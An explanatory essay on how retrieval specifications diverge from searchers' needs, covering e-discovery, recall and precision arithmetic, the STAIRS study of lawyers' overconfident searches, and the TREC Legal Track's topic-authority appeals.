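# Specifying what a searcher wants, so that an AI system finds or flags the right things

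## From what a person wants to what a system pursues

Information retrieval is the field concerned with finding the items in a large collection that meet someone's need. The information need is whatever the person wants to know or find, before putting it into words. A computer system has no access to that need, so it works from a specification, which is everything that determines what counts as success: the request, the written criteria, the labelled examples, the score and the cut-off. When the specification departs from the need, the system still finds what the specification describes. This problem occurs wherever people search or sort at scale: in lawsuits, in hospitals that choose patients for extra care, in welfare and tax offices that choose whom to investigate, and in research that people hand over to language models.

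### The steps from a suspicion to a set of emails

A lawyer for investors who suspect that a company inflated its sales wants evidence of fraud, and the most likely place to find it is the company's email. In American civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other through a process called discovery. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013), a survey of search methods for this purpose, points out that the aim of discovery is evidence of what happened in the world, and that documents are only a means to it. The lawyer wants to know who agreed to what, when, and why, but if she searches only email, she will miss whatever the managers arranged by telephone.

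She must describe what she wants in a written request before she has seen any of the messages, and the company's own lawyers then interpret the request and run the search. She might ask for all documents about revenue from a particular customer. If the false sales went through another customer she has never heard of, her request leaves them out, and the other side has little reason to tell her.

The company's side also decides where to look, usually narrowing the material by employee, date range and file type before any search begins. Later estimates of completeness cover only the material that remains. A message in the mailbox of an assistant who received a copy can be excluded at this stage, and no statistic will reflect the omission.

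A criterion is the written rule for deciding whether a document is relevant, or "responsive", the word lawyers use when a document answers a formal request. Oard and Webber give the example of a request, from a series of retrieval experiments, for documents about retail marketing campaigns for cigarettes. Someone has to decide whether electronic cigarettes count. Legal systems also use different criteria, so the same mailbox yields different sets of documents. Under the US federal rules that Oard and Webber describe, a party had to hand over everything relevant to the request, while the narrower standard in England and Wales covered documents that a party relies on or that help or harm one side's case.

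Reviewers then apply the criterion to individual messages and record each answer as a label. Lawyers use these labels to train and test the software that sorts documents for a lawsuit, a practice known as technology-assisted review. A label leaves out the reviewer's reasons, and the answer often depends on something outside the message. Oard and Webber imagine an email that says only "sure — let's do it!", which could be the answer to a proposal of murder, malfeasance or lunch. Numerous studies have also found surprisingly low agreement between people judging the same documents, and even one person can judge the same document differently on different occasions.

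The software uses the labels to compute a score for each unread message, then ranks the messages by score. This single ranking has to cover everything the lawyer might care about, so messages in a second language, or about a side issue that few labelled examples touched, can all end up at the bottom. With most methods, a score of 0.8 places a message above one that scores 0.4, but it doesn't necessarily mean the message has an 80 percent chance of being relevant.

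The cut-off is the score above which the system retrieves or flags an item. A high cut-off misses more relevant documents and a low one lets in more irrelevant ones, according to *Review validation statistics*, documentation from the review software vendor Relativity. The right cut-off depends on which mistake is worse, and the emails don't contain that information.

Finally, somebody has to decide when to stop searching. In experiments that Oard and Webber cite, reviewers averaged between 20 and 25 documents an hour, so reviewing 100,000 emails would take at least 4,000 hours. The law requires a reasonable effort in proportion to the dispute, not perfection. Searchers who rely on their impression of how much they have found may stop too early, as lawyers did in the STAIRS study of a full-text search system when they wrongly believed they had found most of the evidence.

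### Needs that the searcher cannot put into words

Librarians had studied the step from need to request long before any of this software existed. Robert Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, distinguished four levels of a question, which shade into one another:

1. The visceral need is the actual, unexpressed need, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction.
2. The conscious need is the person's mental description of it, still ambiguous and rambling.
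3. The formalized need is a rational statement of the question in concrete terms.
4. The compromised need is the question as the person presents it to the system, recast to suit what the files can deliver.

Taylor interviewed librarians and information specialists for the paper, but he took the levels from earlier work, his own and James Perry's. They are a way of describing questions and are not based on measurement. The interviews did show him how a skilled librarian works back from the compromised need to the formalized one, and sometimes to the conscious one, before choosing a search. One librarian recalled a visitor who wanted something on "contact terminals". The librarian suggested the spring type, then the soldered type, and learned only after several exchanges that the man meant wrapped terminals. Taylor therefore treated an inquiry as a description of an area of doubt, open to negotiation,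 rather than as a command.

Oard and Webber compare the lawyer's request for documents to Taylor's formalized need. Someone working for the other side later types keywords into the search software, and those keywords are closer to the compromised need.

In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) argued that people typically turn to a search system because they have noticed a gap or misfit in their knowledge, which they called an anomalous state of knowledge. Such people often cannot specify what would repair it, because that is the knowledge they lack. Ordinary retrieval systems are designed as if they could. These systems look for the text that most closely matches the request, and so treat the request as a rough draft of the ideal document. But a request grows out of what the searcher does not know, so it differs in kind from a document, which sets out what its author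 knows. The matching also takes no account of anything the searcher fails to mention.

In a design study with 35 people, Belkin and colleagues found only two whose problems seemed to suit this kind of matching. The researchers relied on intuition to judge what each person's problem called for and did not compare search results, so the finding supports the argument only weakly. They also granted that some searchers know exactly what they want, and that relevance feedback, in which the system revises a query after the user judges some results, improves retrieval.

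The investors' lawyer falls somewhere in between. She cannot list in advance the words a guilty manager would use, but she would probably recognise the message when she read it.

### Queries, examples and instructions

A keyword query requires her to supply the words anyway. She might look for messages that contain "revenue" together with either "backdate" or "side letter". Anyone can inspect such a rule, and the software applies it exactly, but it tests only whether the words are present. It misses the message in which a manager wrote "the usual arrangement" and catches innocent uses of the listed terms. Oard and Webber describe a searcher who enters PMI, meaning the tobacco company Philip Morris International, and gets documents about the Presidential Management Intern program. Searchers cope by breaking the request into concepts, listing alternative words for each, and revising the query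 after reading some results. Because they base the revisions on documents the query has already found, they can still miss a part of the subject that people discuss in entirely different words.

Instead of choosing words, the lawyer can label example messages as relevant or not, and the software works out which features separate the two groups. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, described a system that needs only a short query, a description of the topic or one relevant document to start, and then continuing relevance judgements. The labels don't record why a message is relevant. If every fraudulent message among the examples came from the sales department, the software may learn to find sales department email. It also cannot learn the importance of a feature that never occurs in the examples. The lawyer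 can't easily check what the software has learned because, as Oard and Webber noted, the most effective text classifiers tended to be the least explainable.

A written instruction to a language model states the criterion in prose again. The lawyer can write that a message counts if it shows anyone recording a sale before delivery, or discussing how to hide this from the auditors, and that routine sales forecasts do not count. This makes her reasons explicit, but she leaves out whatever she took for granted, such as whether "anyone" includes outside consultants, what to do with a joke about cooking the books, or the fact that "Lantern" was the managers' private name for the scheme. The model still produces an answer for such messages, based on how people generally use the words, and that answer may look just as definite as its answer for a message the instruction plainly covers.

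People often combine these forms. A query can supply the first examples for a classifier, and a lawyer who relies on a written instruction still needs labelled messages to find out how well it worked.

### Counting what came back

Suppose the company's collection holds 100,000 emails, of which 1,000 are relevant. The base rate, the share of a population that belongs to the class being searched for, is then 1 percent. A search returns 1,250 emails, 500 of them relevant.

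- Recall is the share of all relevant items that the search found: 500 of 1,000, or 50 percent.
- Precision is the share of the items found that are relevant: 500 of 1,250, or 40 percent.
- Elusion is the share of the discarded items that are relevant after all: 500 of 98,750, or about 0.5 percent.

The search missed half of the evidence, yet only about one in 200 of the emails it discarded is relevant. A lawyer who reported only this rate, called elusion, could make the search sound nearly perfect. Elusion would have been only 1 percent even if the search had returned nothing. Oard and Webber warn that elusion has this weakness in large collections with few relevant documents. They also explain that the measure is appealing because a random sample of the discards is enough to estimate it.

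ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a post on a trade association's blog, adds that reviewing such a sample alone can overestimate recall. For instance, if reviewers had been too generous and marked 800 of the 1,250 returned emails as relevant instead of 500, the calculation would show 800 found out of 1,300, a recall of about 62 percent.

Moving the cut-off trades recall against precision. If a lower cut-off returned 5,000 emails, 800 of them relevant, recall would rise to 80 percent and precision would fall to 16 percent.

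In a real case, nobody knows how many emails are relevant, so the number has to be estimated from a sample. The estimate is rough when few documents are relevant. Oard and Webber give the example of a collection of 500,000 documents, 5,000 of them relevant, from which an evaluator draws 2,400 at random. In 95 percent of such samples, the estimated number of relevant documents falls between 3,172 and 7,190. Reviewers' mistakes add a bias that a larger sample does not remove. If reviewers read all 100,000 emails in the company's collection, wrongly accepted 1 percent of the irrelevant ones and overlooked 20 percent of the relevant ones, they would report 1,790 relevant emails instead of 1,000, and 990 of those would be false finds.

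The figures depend just as much on the criterion. Suppose the lawyer first counted only false entries in the accounts as fraud, but now also counts misleading statements to investors. Under the wider definition, 2,000 emails are relevant, including 600 of the 1,250 that the search returned.

| | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant emails in the collection | 1,000 | 2,000 |
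| Emails returned | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Relevant emails returned | 500 | 600 |
| Recall | 50% | 30% |
| Precision | 40% | 48% |
| Elusion | about 0.5% | about 1.4% |

Both columns describe the same 1,250 emails. Precision went up and recall went down because the lawyer changed what she counts as fraud. The search had happened to return 100 of the 1,000 emails that newly count as fraud.

### Failing a specification and meeting a wrong one

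A system may fail to meet its specification, as this search did when it missed half of the emails that fit the narrow definition. It may also meet a specification that was wrong. A system that returned exactly the 1,000 emails that fit the narrow definition would have 100 percent recall and precision against that definition. But if the investors needed evidence of fraud in the wide sense, it would still miss half of it.

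An ordinary accuracy test would reveal the trouble with the poorer search but no fault in the better system. Such a test measures how often a system's output matches the labels that people assigned to a set of examples by applying the written criterion. If the criterion is too narrow, the labels are too narrow in the same way, and a system with that fault passes. Neither a larger test set nor more careful reviewers would help, since careful reviewers follow the criterion more exactly.

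Accuracy is a poor measure here even of plain failure. The search that found half of the relevant emails under the narrow definition matches 98.75 percent of the labels, but a system that returned nothing would match 99 percent.

The same blind spot exists when the label comes from an existing record rather than a reviewer. A proxy is recorded information used in place of what the searcher wants, which nobody recorded. For example, a health system may use the cost of a patient's care in place of how ill the patient is. Testing the AI system against cost shows how well it predicts cost, but can't show whether cost was a good substitute for illness, because the test has no data on illness.

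People need evidence from outside a specification to discover that it is wrong. The lawyer can read a sample of the discarded emails and judge whether she wants any of them, without relying on the written criterion. Or she may discover the error later, when a witness describes a deal that none of the returned emails mentions.

It is not always clear, though, when the specification should match the need. Taylor expected a need to change as information comes in, and Belkin and colleagues expected the searcher's view of the problem to change after each exchange with the system. A definition of fraud that suited the lawyer in the first week may be too narrow by the fourth because of emails the search turned up, but it would be odd to call the original definition a mistake.

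## Lawyers who believed they had found most of the evidence

A searcher keeps revising her request only while she suspects something is missing. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied two lawyers who revised their searches many times. The lawyers stopped once they believed they had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents, but on average they had found about 20 percent.

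### The collection and the searches

The lawyers were defending a company in a $237 million lawsuit, which Blair (1996) identified ten years later in *STAIRS Redux*. The City of San Francisco had sued the contractors who built the Bay Area Rapid Transit rail system over cost overruns, missed deadlines and poor performance.

The company kept just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages on paper, in STAIRS, a search system that IBM sold. STAIRS ran keyword queries, and searchers could join words with AND, OR and NOT or require them to appear in the same sentence or paragraph. This is called full-text search, but according to *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986), editors had generally stored only the parts of each document that they considered most significant or representative, so queries could not match the rest.

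The two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals, who knew both the case and the software, turned each request into queries and sent copies of the results to the lawyer who had made it. The lawyer marked every document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searching as often as needed. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, which meant believing that it had found more than 75 percent of the documents in the first three categories. The lawyers also wanted every vital document.

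These were good conditions for a search. The lawyers and paralegals had spent a year choosing the documents for the collection, and IBM brought potential customers to watch them use the system.

Blair and Maron measured the results of 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their methods.

| | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 20.0% | 2.8% | 78.7% |
| Precision | 79.0% | 19.6% | 100% |

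Only one of the 40 searches reached 75 percent recall, and the next best reached 50 percent. The search with the lowest recall had perfect precision.

The searches did better on vital documents, with an average recall of 48 percent. But this figure leaves out 13 requests for which nobody found a vital document. If the collection held at least one for each of those requests, the average would fall to about 33 percent.

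### How the researchers estimated recall

The lawyers had already read everything the searches returned, but to calculate recall, the researchers also needed an estimate of what the searches had missed. A typical request had only 100 to 200 relevant documents among the 40,000, and when the researchers sampled at random from the whole collection, they found no missed documents. They therefore looked in places where missed documents were more likely to be:

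1. They started from a query whose results had satisfied the lawyer. Suppose it returned documents containing all four of the words "accident", "train", "brake" and "report".
2. They wrote new queries that excluded one, two or three of those words. One might return documents with "accident", "train" and "brake" but without "report". A four-word query gives 14 such sets, which overlap neither with each other nor with the original results. The researchers also added synonyms to widen the sets.
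3. They drew random samples from these sets and gave them to the lawyer, who judged them without knowing that they were not ordinary search results.
4. They used the share of relevant documents in each sample to estimate how many relevant documents the whole set contained.
5. They added these estimates to the number of relevant documents the search had found, and used the total to calculate recall.

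Suppose a search found 30 relevant documents and the neighbouring sets contain 600 documents. If 20 of 100 documents sampled from them are relevant, the search missed about 120 relevant documents in those sets. Recall is then about 30 out of 150, or 20 percent.

The calculation is subject to the usual sampling error, and it also leaves out relevant documents outside the sampled sets. If there were another 50 elsewhere in the collection, recall in the example would be 15 percent. Blair and Maron therefore presented their figures as maximum values, and thought they might have found less than half of the missed documents. Blair's margin of about 5 percentage points around the average of 20 percent does not account for documents outside the sets.

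The estimate also depends on how hard the researchers look, because a half-hearted search for missed documents makes a system look better than it is. "A sloppy evaluator can make an entire career out of bad recall estimations", Blair wrote in 1996. He considered this a major reason recall figures from different studies are hard to compare.

The lawyers' judgements seem to have added little error. When the researchers sent them some of the same documents again, weeks or months later, the lawyers never changed a judgement from relevant to irrelevant or the reverse. It also helped that they didn't know which documents came from the samples. Reviewers today often know that they are checking discarded documents, and ACEDS lists the resulting bias as one possible reason why recall estimates can differ drastically.

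### What people called the accident

For one request, about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" or "accidents" together with several relevant names. Blair and Maron later found documents that called it an "event", "incident", "situation", "problem" or "difficulty", often without any of the names. The word often depended on the writer's point of view. People who criticised what had happened wrote "accident", while those who were involved, and perhaps to blame, tended to write something like "unfortunate situation". A search for "accident" would therefore tend to miss documents written by the people whose conduct was in question.

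Other documents referred to the accident only indirectly, as "the subject of your last letter", or described the technical fault without mentioning the accident. The minutes of one meeting opened with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. Some relevant documents were written before the accident, so they couldn't mention it.

Another request used the phrase "trap correction". Some documents called the same thing the "wire warp" and others the "shunt correction system". The researchers then learned the name of its inventor, whose own documents called it the "Roman circle method". Documents about a test in another city used "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours on this search and stopped only because they ran out of time.

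For one request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers found 26 more words and phrases that led to relevant documents. For another, the paralegals had used four terms, and the researchers added 44. Documents relevant to a search for "steel quantity" listed numbers of girders, beams and frames without using that phrase. Searches missed other documents because of misspellings such as "guage".

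The searchers could not list all of this in advance. They couldn't rely on broad queries either, since many single words returned more than 10,000 documents. They had to add words to narrow the results, and each added word risked excluding relevant documents. Blair and Maron illustrated the effect with assumed probabilities. Suppose a searcher has a 60 percent chance of choosing one useful word, which occurs in 70 percent of the relevant documents, and a 50 percent chance of choosing another, which occurs in 60 percent. The chance that the searcher requires both words and a given relevant document contains them is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12.6 percent. The calculation treats these chances as independent, which exaggerates the loss if such words tend to occur together. It also covers only one query, while the paralegals ran many for each request.

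To test whether lawyers would do better without paralegals in between, Blair and Maron had a lawyer repeat five of the searches at the terminal. The lawyer's average recall was 15 percent, compared with 11 percent for the paralegals on the same requests. The difference was not statistically significant, and five requests are too few to rule out a real improvement, but the lawyer's recall was far below 75 percent.

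### Why the lawyers were satisfied

The lawyers saw only what the searches had retrieved, and roughly four out of five of those documents were useful. They could not tell from these documents how many other useful ones were missing. In 1960, Don Swanson, an early researcher on text searching, had called this mistake the "fallacy of abundance", in which people who easily find a lot on a subject assume that little remains hidden.

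Blair tested in his 1986 article whether the lawyers were satisfied because they mistook precision for recall, and found that this was not a full explanation. They sometimes asked for more searching even though more than 75 percent of the first results were relevant, and they sometimes said they were satisfied after precision had dropped. When they accepted the first results without further searching, average precision was 85 percent, not significantly above the overall average of 79 percent.

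Knowing the case did not keep the lawyers from overestimating how much they had found. They had seen every document in the collection before, and at times they said they remembered more relevant ones than the search had found. They kept searching, but by the time they finished, they always believed they had found at least 75 percent. Blair attributes this to people remembering the gist of a document but not its wording. The lawyers could reliably recognise a relevant document when they saw it, but they could not supply the words that would retrieve it.

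The lawyers' confidence also affected the case itself. According to Blair, the city settled partly because the company had persuaded it that the company had better control of the evidence. The parties settled shortly before the researchers measured how much the searches had missed, so the study did not affect the outcome.

### Gerard Salton's objections

Gerard Salton, a Cornell computer scientist who worked on automatic indexing, disputed Blair and Maron's conclusions. They had suggested that when a searcher needs high recall, having people assign subject terms to each document would be preferable to full-text search. Salton (1986), in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, pointed out that they had not compared the two methods. Blair and Maron (1990) answered his criticisms point by point in *Full-text information retrieval*.

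Salton was right about the missing comparison. Blair acknowledged in 1996 that the researchers had not made one, though he doubted that manual indexing would have done much worse than 20 percent. He also explained that cost had shaped their harsh verdict. In the late 1970s, documents had to be typed into STAIRS, which cost $26 each and over $1 million for the collection. By 1996, most documents began in electronic form, and Blair accepted that simple full-text search was arguably better than nothing. He still considered it inadequate on its own for searchers who needed to find nearly everything relevant.

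Salton also argued that 20 percent recall with high precision was a normal result for narrow searches. His main example was Medlars, a biomedical literature search service that relied on human indexers. Its narrow searches had 19 percent recall and 80 percent precision, almost the same as STAIRS. Its broad searches reached 89 percent recall at 20 percent precision, and returned only 500 to 600 of more than 700,000 documents. Salton took this as evidence that searchers could broaden their queries without getting too many documents to read.

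However, Medlars is a weak guide to the lawsuit. As Salton noted, its documents covered all of biomedicine, which probably made irrelevant ones easier to exclude, whereas every document in the STAIRS collection concerned the same dispute. Blair had also argued in 1986 that the Medlars evaluation used an unreliable method to estimate recall.

Salton had a better example in a test on 44,000 documents from NASA's collections, about as many as in the STAIRS test. Searches of the titles and abstracts reached 63 percent precision and 78 percent recall, which was higher recall than human indexing achieved. This counts against the idea that a large collection is enough to ruin recall. Blair and Maron had argued that recall falls as a collection grows, but they had not tested STAIRS on collections of different sizes. However, people writing abstracts are trying to make the subject clear, which is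 often not true of someone writing a letter about an accident he may be to blame for.

Even if 20 percent recall was normal, Salton's comparisons don't refute the finding that the lawyers needed 75 percent and thought they had it. Because they didn't know their recall was low, they could not choose to accept more irrelevant documents in order to raise it.

He proposed giving a word more weight if it occurred often in a document but in few others, so that the system could rank documents by how well they matched the query. Blair later reported that none of the five ranking formulas in STAIRS produced an order that correlated significantly with the lawyers' judgements. But those formulas counted words only within the documents already retrieved, which Salton had criticised. Reordering also cannot bring back a document that the query missed. Blair's test therefore doesn't refute the proposal.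 Lewis and Sparck Jones (1996), in *Natural language processing for information retrieval*, reviewed the research and concluded that simple statistical techniques can be effective.

### Searching by meaning

Some systems can return a document that contains none of the words in the query, because they use associations between words or compare meanings. Blair described early versions in 1996, calling them "concept retrieval". Tay argues in *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search* that AND, OR and NOT queries may no longer be the right foundation for search, now that systems can combine several methods or have a language model run a series of searches.

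The 20 percent figure comes from one kind of word search on one collection. The researchers did not run the same requests through a system that matched meaning, so the figure does not measure how well such a system would perform. Even with one, the lawyers would still have trouble judging how much they had missed, because they would see only the documents it returned.

A newer system might well connect "accident" with "unfortunate situation", or "steel quantity" with a list of girders, because these links follow from how people generally use the words. "Air truck" is harder, because a system could learn that it refers to trap correction only from other documents in the collection. A system that ran repeated searches might work this out as the researchers did, provided it found the intermediate documents.

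STAIRS came with a tool for linking related terms. An engineer spent 18 months filling it in, at a cost of about $150,000, and it led to no relevant documents that ordinary word searches had missed. He had linked engineering terms, but the lawyers needed the different ways people talked about the legal issues. To find the meeting where everyone knew why they were there, a system would need information about who attended and what had happened shortly before, because the opening words do not mention the accident.

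## One lawyer's definition of relevance: the TREC Legal Track

In the STAIRS study, the lawyers who wanted the documents also judged their relevance, so their view was the standard. But in many large lawsuits, one side writes the request, a senior lawyer on the other side interprets it, and hired reviewers or a software company apply that interpretation. These people can disagree about whether a document is relevant, and measured recall then depends on whose judgments the evaluator treats as correct.

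From 2006 to 2011, lawyers and computer scientists tested methods for finding documents relevant to lawsuits in a series of experiments called the Legal Track. It was part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST organises so that research groups can compare methods on the same documents.

### Mock lawsuits over real documents

*An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022), a history of the experiments, credits the idea to a lawyer, Jason Baron. He was director of litigation at the US National Archives when the government had to search White House emails for its lawsuit against the tobacco company Philip Morris. Keywords flagged about 200,000 records, which 25 archivists and lawyers took six months to review. They had no time to check even a sample of the other 19.8 million. Baron worried about the relevant documents left among these, which he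 later called "dark matter", and he approached TREC about testing better methods.

The organisers began with about 7 million documents that tobacco companies had released under a legal settlement. In 2009 they added 569,034 email messages from the mailboxes of about 150 employees of Enron, the energy company whose shareholders had sued it for fraud. Lawyers wrote complaints for imaginary lawsuits, along with the requests for documents that one side might send the other. For the Enron emails, they wrote a securities fraud complaint by investors and seven requests.

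Each request asked for all documents that "describe, discuss, refer to, report on, or relate to" some subject. One subject was the "alteration, destruction, retention, lack of retention, deletion, or shredding of documents" or other evidence. Read literally, "retention" covers an email asking a colleague to keep a copy of a contract, and "deletion" covers an automatic warning that a mailbox is full. Investors looking for a cover-up probably want neither message. Another request concerned "fantasy football, gambling on football, and related activities", including teams, players and games. It is unclear whether this includes an invitation to watch a match at a bar, a father's message about his son's practice, or an email about what Americans call soccer.

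### Why one lawyer had the last word

In the early experiments, volunteers judged relevance. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) reports that when new volunteers in 2007 rejudged some of the documents from 2006, they accepted only 64 percent of those the earlier volunteers had marked relevant, and 10 percent of those the earlier volunteers had rejected. A search company's score could therefore depend on who judged its results.

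In a real lawsuit, a senior lawyer has to certify to the court that the response to a request is complete and correct, so a search company has to follow that lawyer's interpretation of the request. In 2008 the track's organisers copied this arrangement by assigning each request to one experienced lawyer, called the topic authority, whose view of relevance was final.

The authority had to consider more than a document's subject. According to the TREC Legal Track's *Interactive Task Guidelines* (2009), a broad interpretation makes the other side less likely to complain about missing documents, while a narrow one avoids handing over damaging documents that the client could arguably have kept back. The authority was playing a lawyer for the company that held the emails, not for the investors who wanted them, so a system could reproduce the authority's view perfectly and still leave out something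 the investors needed.

In 2009 the procedure for each request was as follows:

1. A team could question the topic authority for up to 10 hours, by telephone or email, and ask for rulings on example documents.
2. The team then marked every message in the collection as relevant or not.
3. The organisers grouped the messages according to which teams had selected them and drew a random sample from each group, including the messages that no team had selected.
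4. Law students, other volunteers and professional reviewers judged the sampled documents. They had written guidelines, which repeated much of what the authority had told the teams.
5. Each team saw these judgments and could appeal to the authority against any that it thought wrong, with written reasons. The organisers removed the teams' names from the appeals.
6. The authority ruled on the appeals. All other judgments stood, and the organisers used the final set to estimate each team's recall and precision.

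Eleven teams, eight of them from companies, submitted 24 sets of results. Because the organisers sampled from the whole collection, they could detect losses that would not show up in a search company's own statistics. ZL Technologies, for example, submitted two sets of results for a request about Enron's financial forecasts. Its search of all the mailboxes had a recall of 17.5 percent. When it narrowed the collection to certain employees' mailboxes before searching, as lawyers often do to save money, recall was 2.9 percent.

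### How far the appeals moved the scores

The teams made 3,795 appeals and won 3,469 of them, or 91 percent. Because some appeals concerned the same documents, the authorities reversed fewer judgments than that, about 2,650 of roughly 47,300, according to figures in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012). They reversed 29 percent of the judgments that a document was relevant, but only 3 percent of the judgments that it was not.

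The reversals were concentrated in certain requests. The authority rejected 54 percent of the documents that reviewers had marked relevant to a request about energy schedules and bids, compared with 2.5 percent for the football request.

Although the authorities reversed only about 6 percent of judgments overall, some scores changed enormously. Hedin and colleagues published the final scores and the sample counts, from which one can calculate the scores before the appeals. These are the results for the request about destroying or keeping documents:

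| Team | Recall before appeals | Recall after | Precision before appeals | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5 | 14% | 76% | 22% | 84% |
| Applied Discovery | 12% | 30% | 4% | 8% |
| Cleary Gottlieb and Backstop | 7% | 20% | 9% | 17% |

The appeals changed only the answers used to score the teams' results, not the results themselves. H5, a search company, disagreed with the reviewers about 240 sampled documents. It appealed 234 of those judgments and won 200 of the appeals. Applied Discovery made no appeals, but its scores rose because of the other teams' appeals.

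Part of the change came from messages that no team had selected. The reviewers had marked 18 of the 2,710 sampled messages in this group as relevant. Each sampled message stood for about 200 others, which implied that the group contained about 3,700 relevant messages. After the appeals, only three of the sampled messages counted as relevant, and the estimate fell to about 600.

Scores changed much less where the reviewers and the authority had understood the request the same way. On the football request, the University of Waterloo's recall rose from 71 to 76 percent and its precision from 75 to 91 percent.

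The appeals process corrected a mistake only if a team appealed it. On a request about financial analysts, one team made no appeals and the other made few, and the organisers warned against drawing any conclusion from the scores. On the other requests too, teams that appealed more of their disagreements tended to gain more. Their gains weren't necessarily unfair. Hedin and colleagues suggested that a team that understood the authority's view well would be better both at searching and at spotting reviewers' mistakes. But no team had a reason to appeal a mistake in its own favour.

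The appeals also revealed that one reviewer had marked 64 percent of a batch as relevant, when the average for other batches was 9 percent. The batch was for a request about a type of commodity deal, but the reviewer had accepted emails about football, perhaps thinking that a document could match any of the seven requests. The organisers threw out the batch.

### What the authorities said afterwards

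In joint reflections for the TREC Legal Track, the seven topic authorities said they were surprised by how little the teams had consulted them. For 20 of the 24 sets of results, the teams used less than half of the available time, and for two they used none. The authorities thought the quality of a team's questions mattered more than the length of the conversation. They found it easier to rule on a particular document than on a category described in the abstract, and they wished more teams had asked about borderline cases.

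Delgado and colleagues report that organisers, authorities and teams agreed that more time with the authority was better. They drew on documents from the experiments and seven interviews with organisers, so their evidence shows what participants believed. In the 2009 results, teams that spent more time did tend to score higher, but there were too few results to rule out chance.

The authorities also said their view of relevance had become more precise during the work, as can happen to anyone who labels examples, so the definition was less stable than the procedure suggests. The organisers had asked them not to volunteer to one team what had come up only in discussion with another, so teams working on the same request could have different versions of the definition. The authorities noticed this in some appeals, where a team argued from a simple rule that the authority had since refined in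 answering another team.

They were troubled by the "many flagrant errors" that the appeals revealed in the reviewers' judgments, and several authorities became less confident in human review.

### Mistakes or differences of opinion

Other studies had already found that reviewers disagree. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010), Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot compared an original review with two later reviews of the same documents. Grossman and Cormack report that the two later teams agreed with each other on 70.2 percent of the documents, and with the original review on 75.5 and 72.0 percent.

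These percentages make the reviewers look more consistent than they may have been, because they count documents that both sides rejected. Suppose two reviewers each mark 15 of 100 documents as relevant, but only three are the same. They agree on those three and on the 73 that neither marked, so their agreement is 76 percent. But of the 27 documents that at least one of them marked, they agree on only 11 percent.

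The second figure is overlap. Ellen Voorhees's *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000) measured it for three sets of assessors who judged the same documents on 49 subjects in an earlier TREC experiment. Overlap between pairs ranged from 42 to 49 percent, according to Grossman and Cormack's *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011). Voorhees concluded that 65 percent recall at 65 percent precision was a practical upper limit for a search system, because people agreed with one another only to that extent.

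Some writers took such figures as evidence that relevance is a matter of opinion, and that no set of correct answers can exist for measuring a search. Grossman and Cormack count Eli Nelson's *The False Dichotomy of Relevance* (2011) among the works that suggest this.

Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, answered in their 2012 article that people also disagree about questions with a definite answer. They showed 11 people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, 25 drawings of the letter T and asked them to judge without a ruler which were taller than they were wide. In every drawing the height and width differed by more than 5 percent, yet the 11 participants picked out nine different sets of letters, including the empty set, which two chose. Their accuracy ranged from 48 to 96 percent. We therefore can't infer from disagreement alone whether a correct answer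 exists.

Grossman and Cormack then examined a random sample of the Enron documents on which a topic authority had overruled a reviewer. They compared each document with the request and the written guidelines, and classed it as clearly relevant, clearly irrelevant or arguable. Fewer than 10 percent were arguable. In the rest, they thought that either the reviewer or the authority had made a mistake. One email, for example, contained the phrase "rip it to shreds", and they saw no reasonable way to count it as being about shredding evidence.

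This is good evidence that reviewers often fail to apply a written criterion, but weaker evidence about disagreement in general. Grossman and Cormack sampled only judgments that a team had challenged and a topic authority had reversed, which probably left out many borderline cases. They also made the classifications themselves, and Grossman had been the topic authority for the request about destroying documents.

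The organisers gave each request to a single authority, so the experiments also cannot show how far two senior lawyers' guidelines would have differed. They might well have differed, since an authority could choose a broad or narrow interpretation to suit the client. A reviewer who accepts a routine mailbox warning after the authority has excluded such warnings has made a mistake, but competent lawyers can still disagree about whether to exclude them.

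This distinction also helps explain how some systems exceeded Voorhees's supposed limit. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) cites published results well above 65 percent for systems that learn from relevance judgments. In the 2009 experiment, four of the 24 sets of results had recall and precision of at least 70 percent. Voorhees's limit reflects how closely one assessor's judgments match another's. A team that can question the person whose judgments count, and apply the answers consistently, may match that person's judgments better than a second assessor would.

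### Why a reliable ranking can come with unreliable recall

Voorhees also found that disagreement among assessors rarely changes which of two search systems scores higher. On the request about destroying documents, for example, H5 had the highest recall both before and after the appeals, followed by Applied Discovery and then the team from Cleary Gottlieb and Backstop. The order by precision did not change either.

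Every system's recall depends on the same estimated total of relevant documents. If the estimate is twice what it should be, every system's recall is half what it should be, but the systems' ranking stays the same. Mistakes in judging the documents that the systems found can affect one system more than another, although they often affect better and worse systems similarly.

A researcher choosing between two systems may need to know only which one ranks higher, but a lawyer who has to tell a court how much of the evidence her search found needs the recall figure itself. A few relevance judgments can change that figure drastically.

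In another part of the 2009 experiments, reviewers judged new samples from the 6.9 million tobacco documents, using requests from earlier years. For one request, the estimated number of relevant documents in the collection rose from 95 under the older judgments to 26,404 under the new ones. Nearly all of the increase came from three sampled documents, each of which stood for about 8,000 others. Three different reviewers, who each judged 500 documents, had marked them relevant. Hedin and colleagues read the three documents and thought all three judgments were mistakes.

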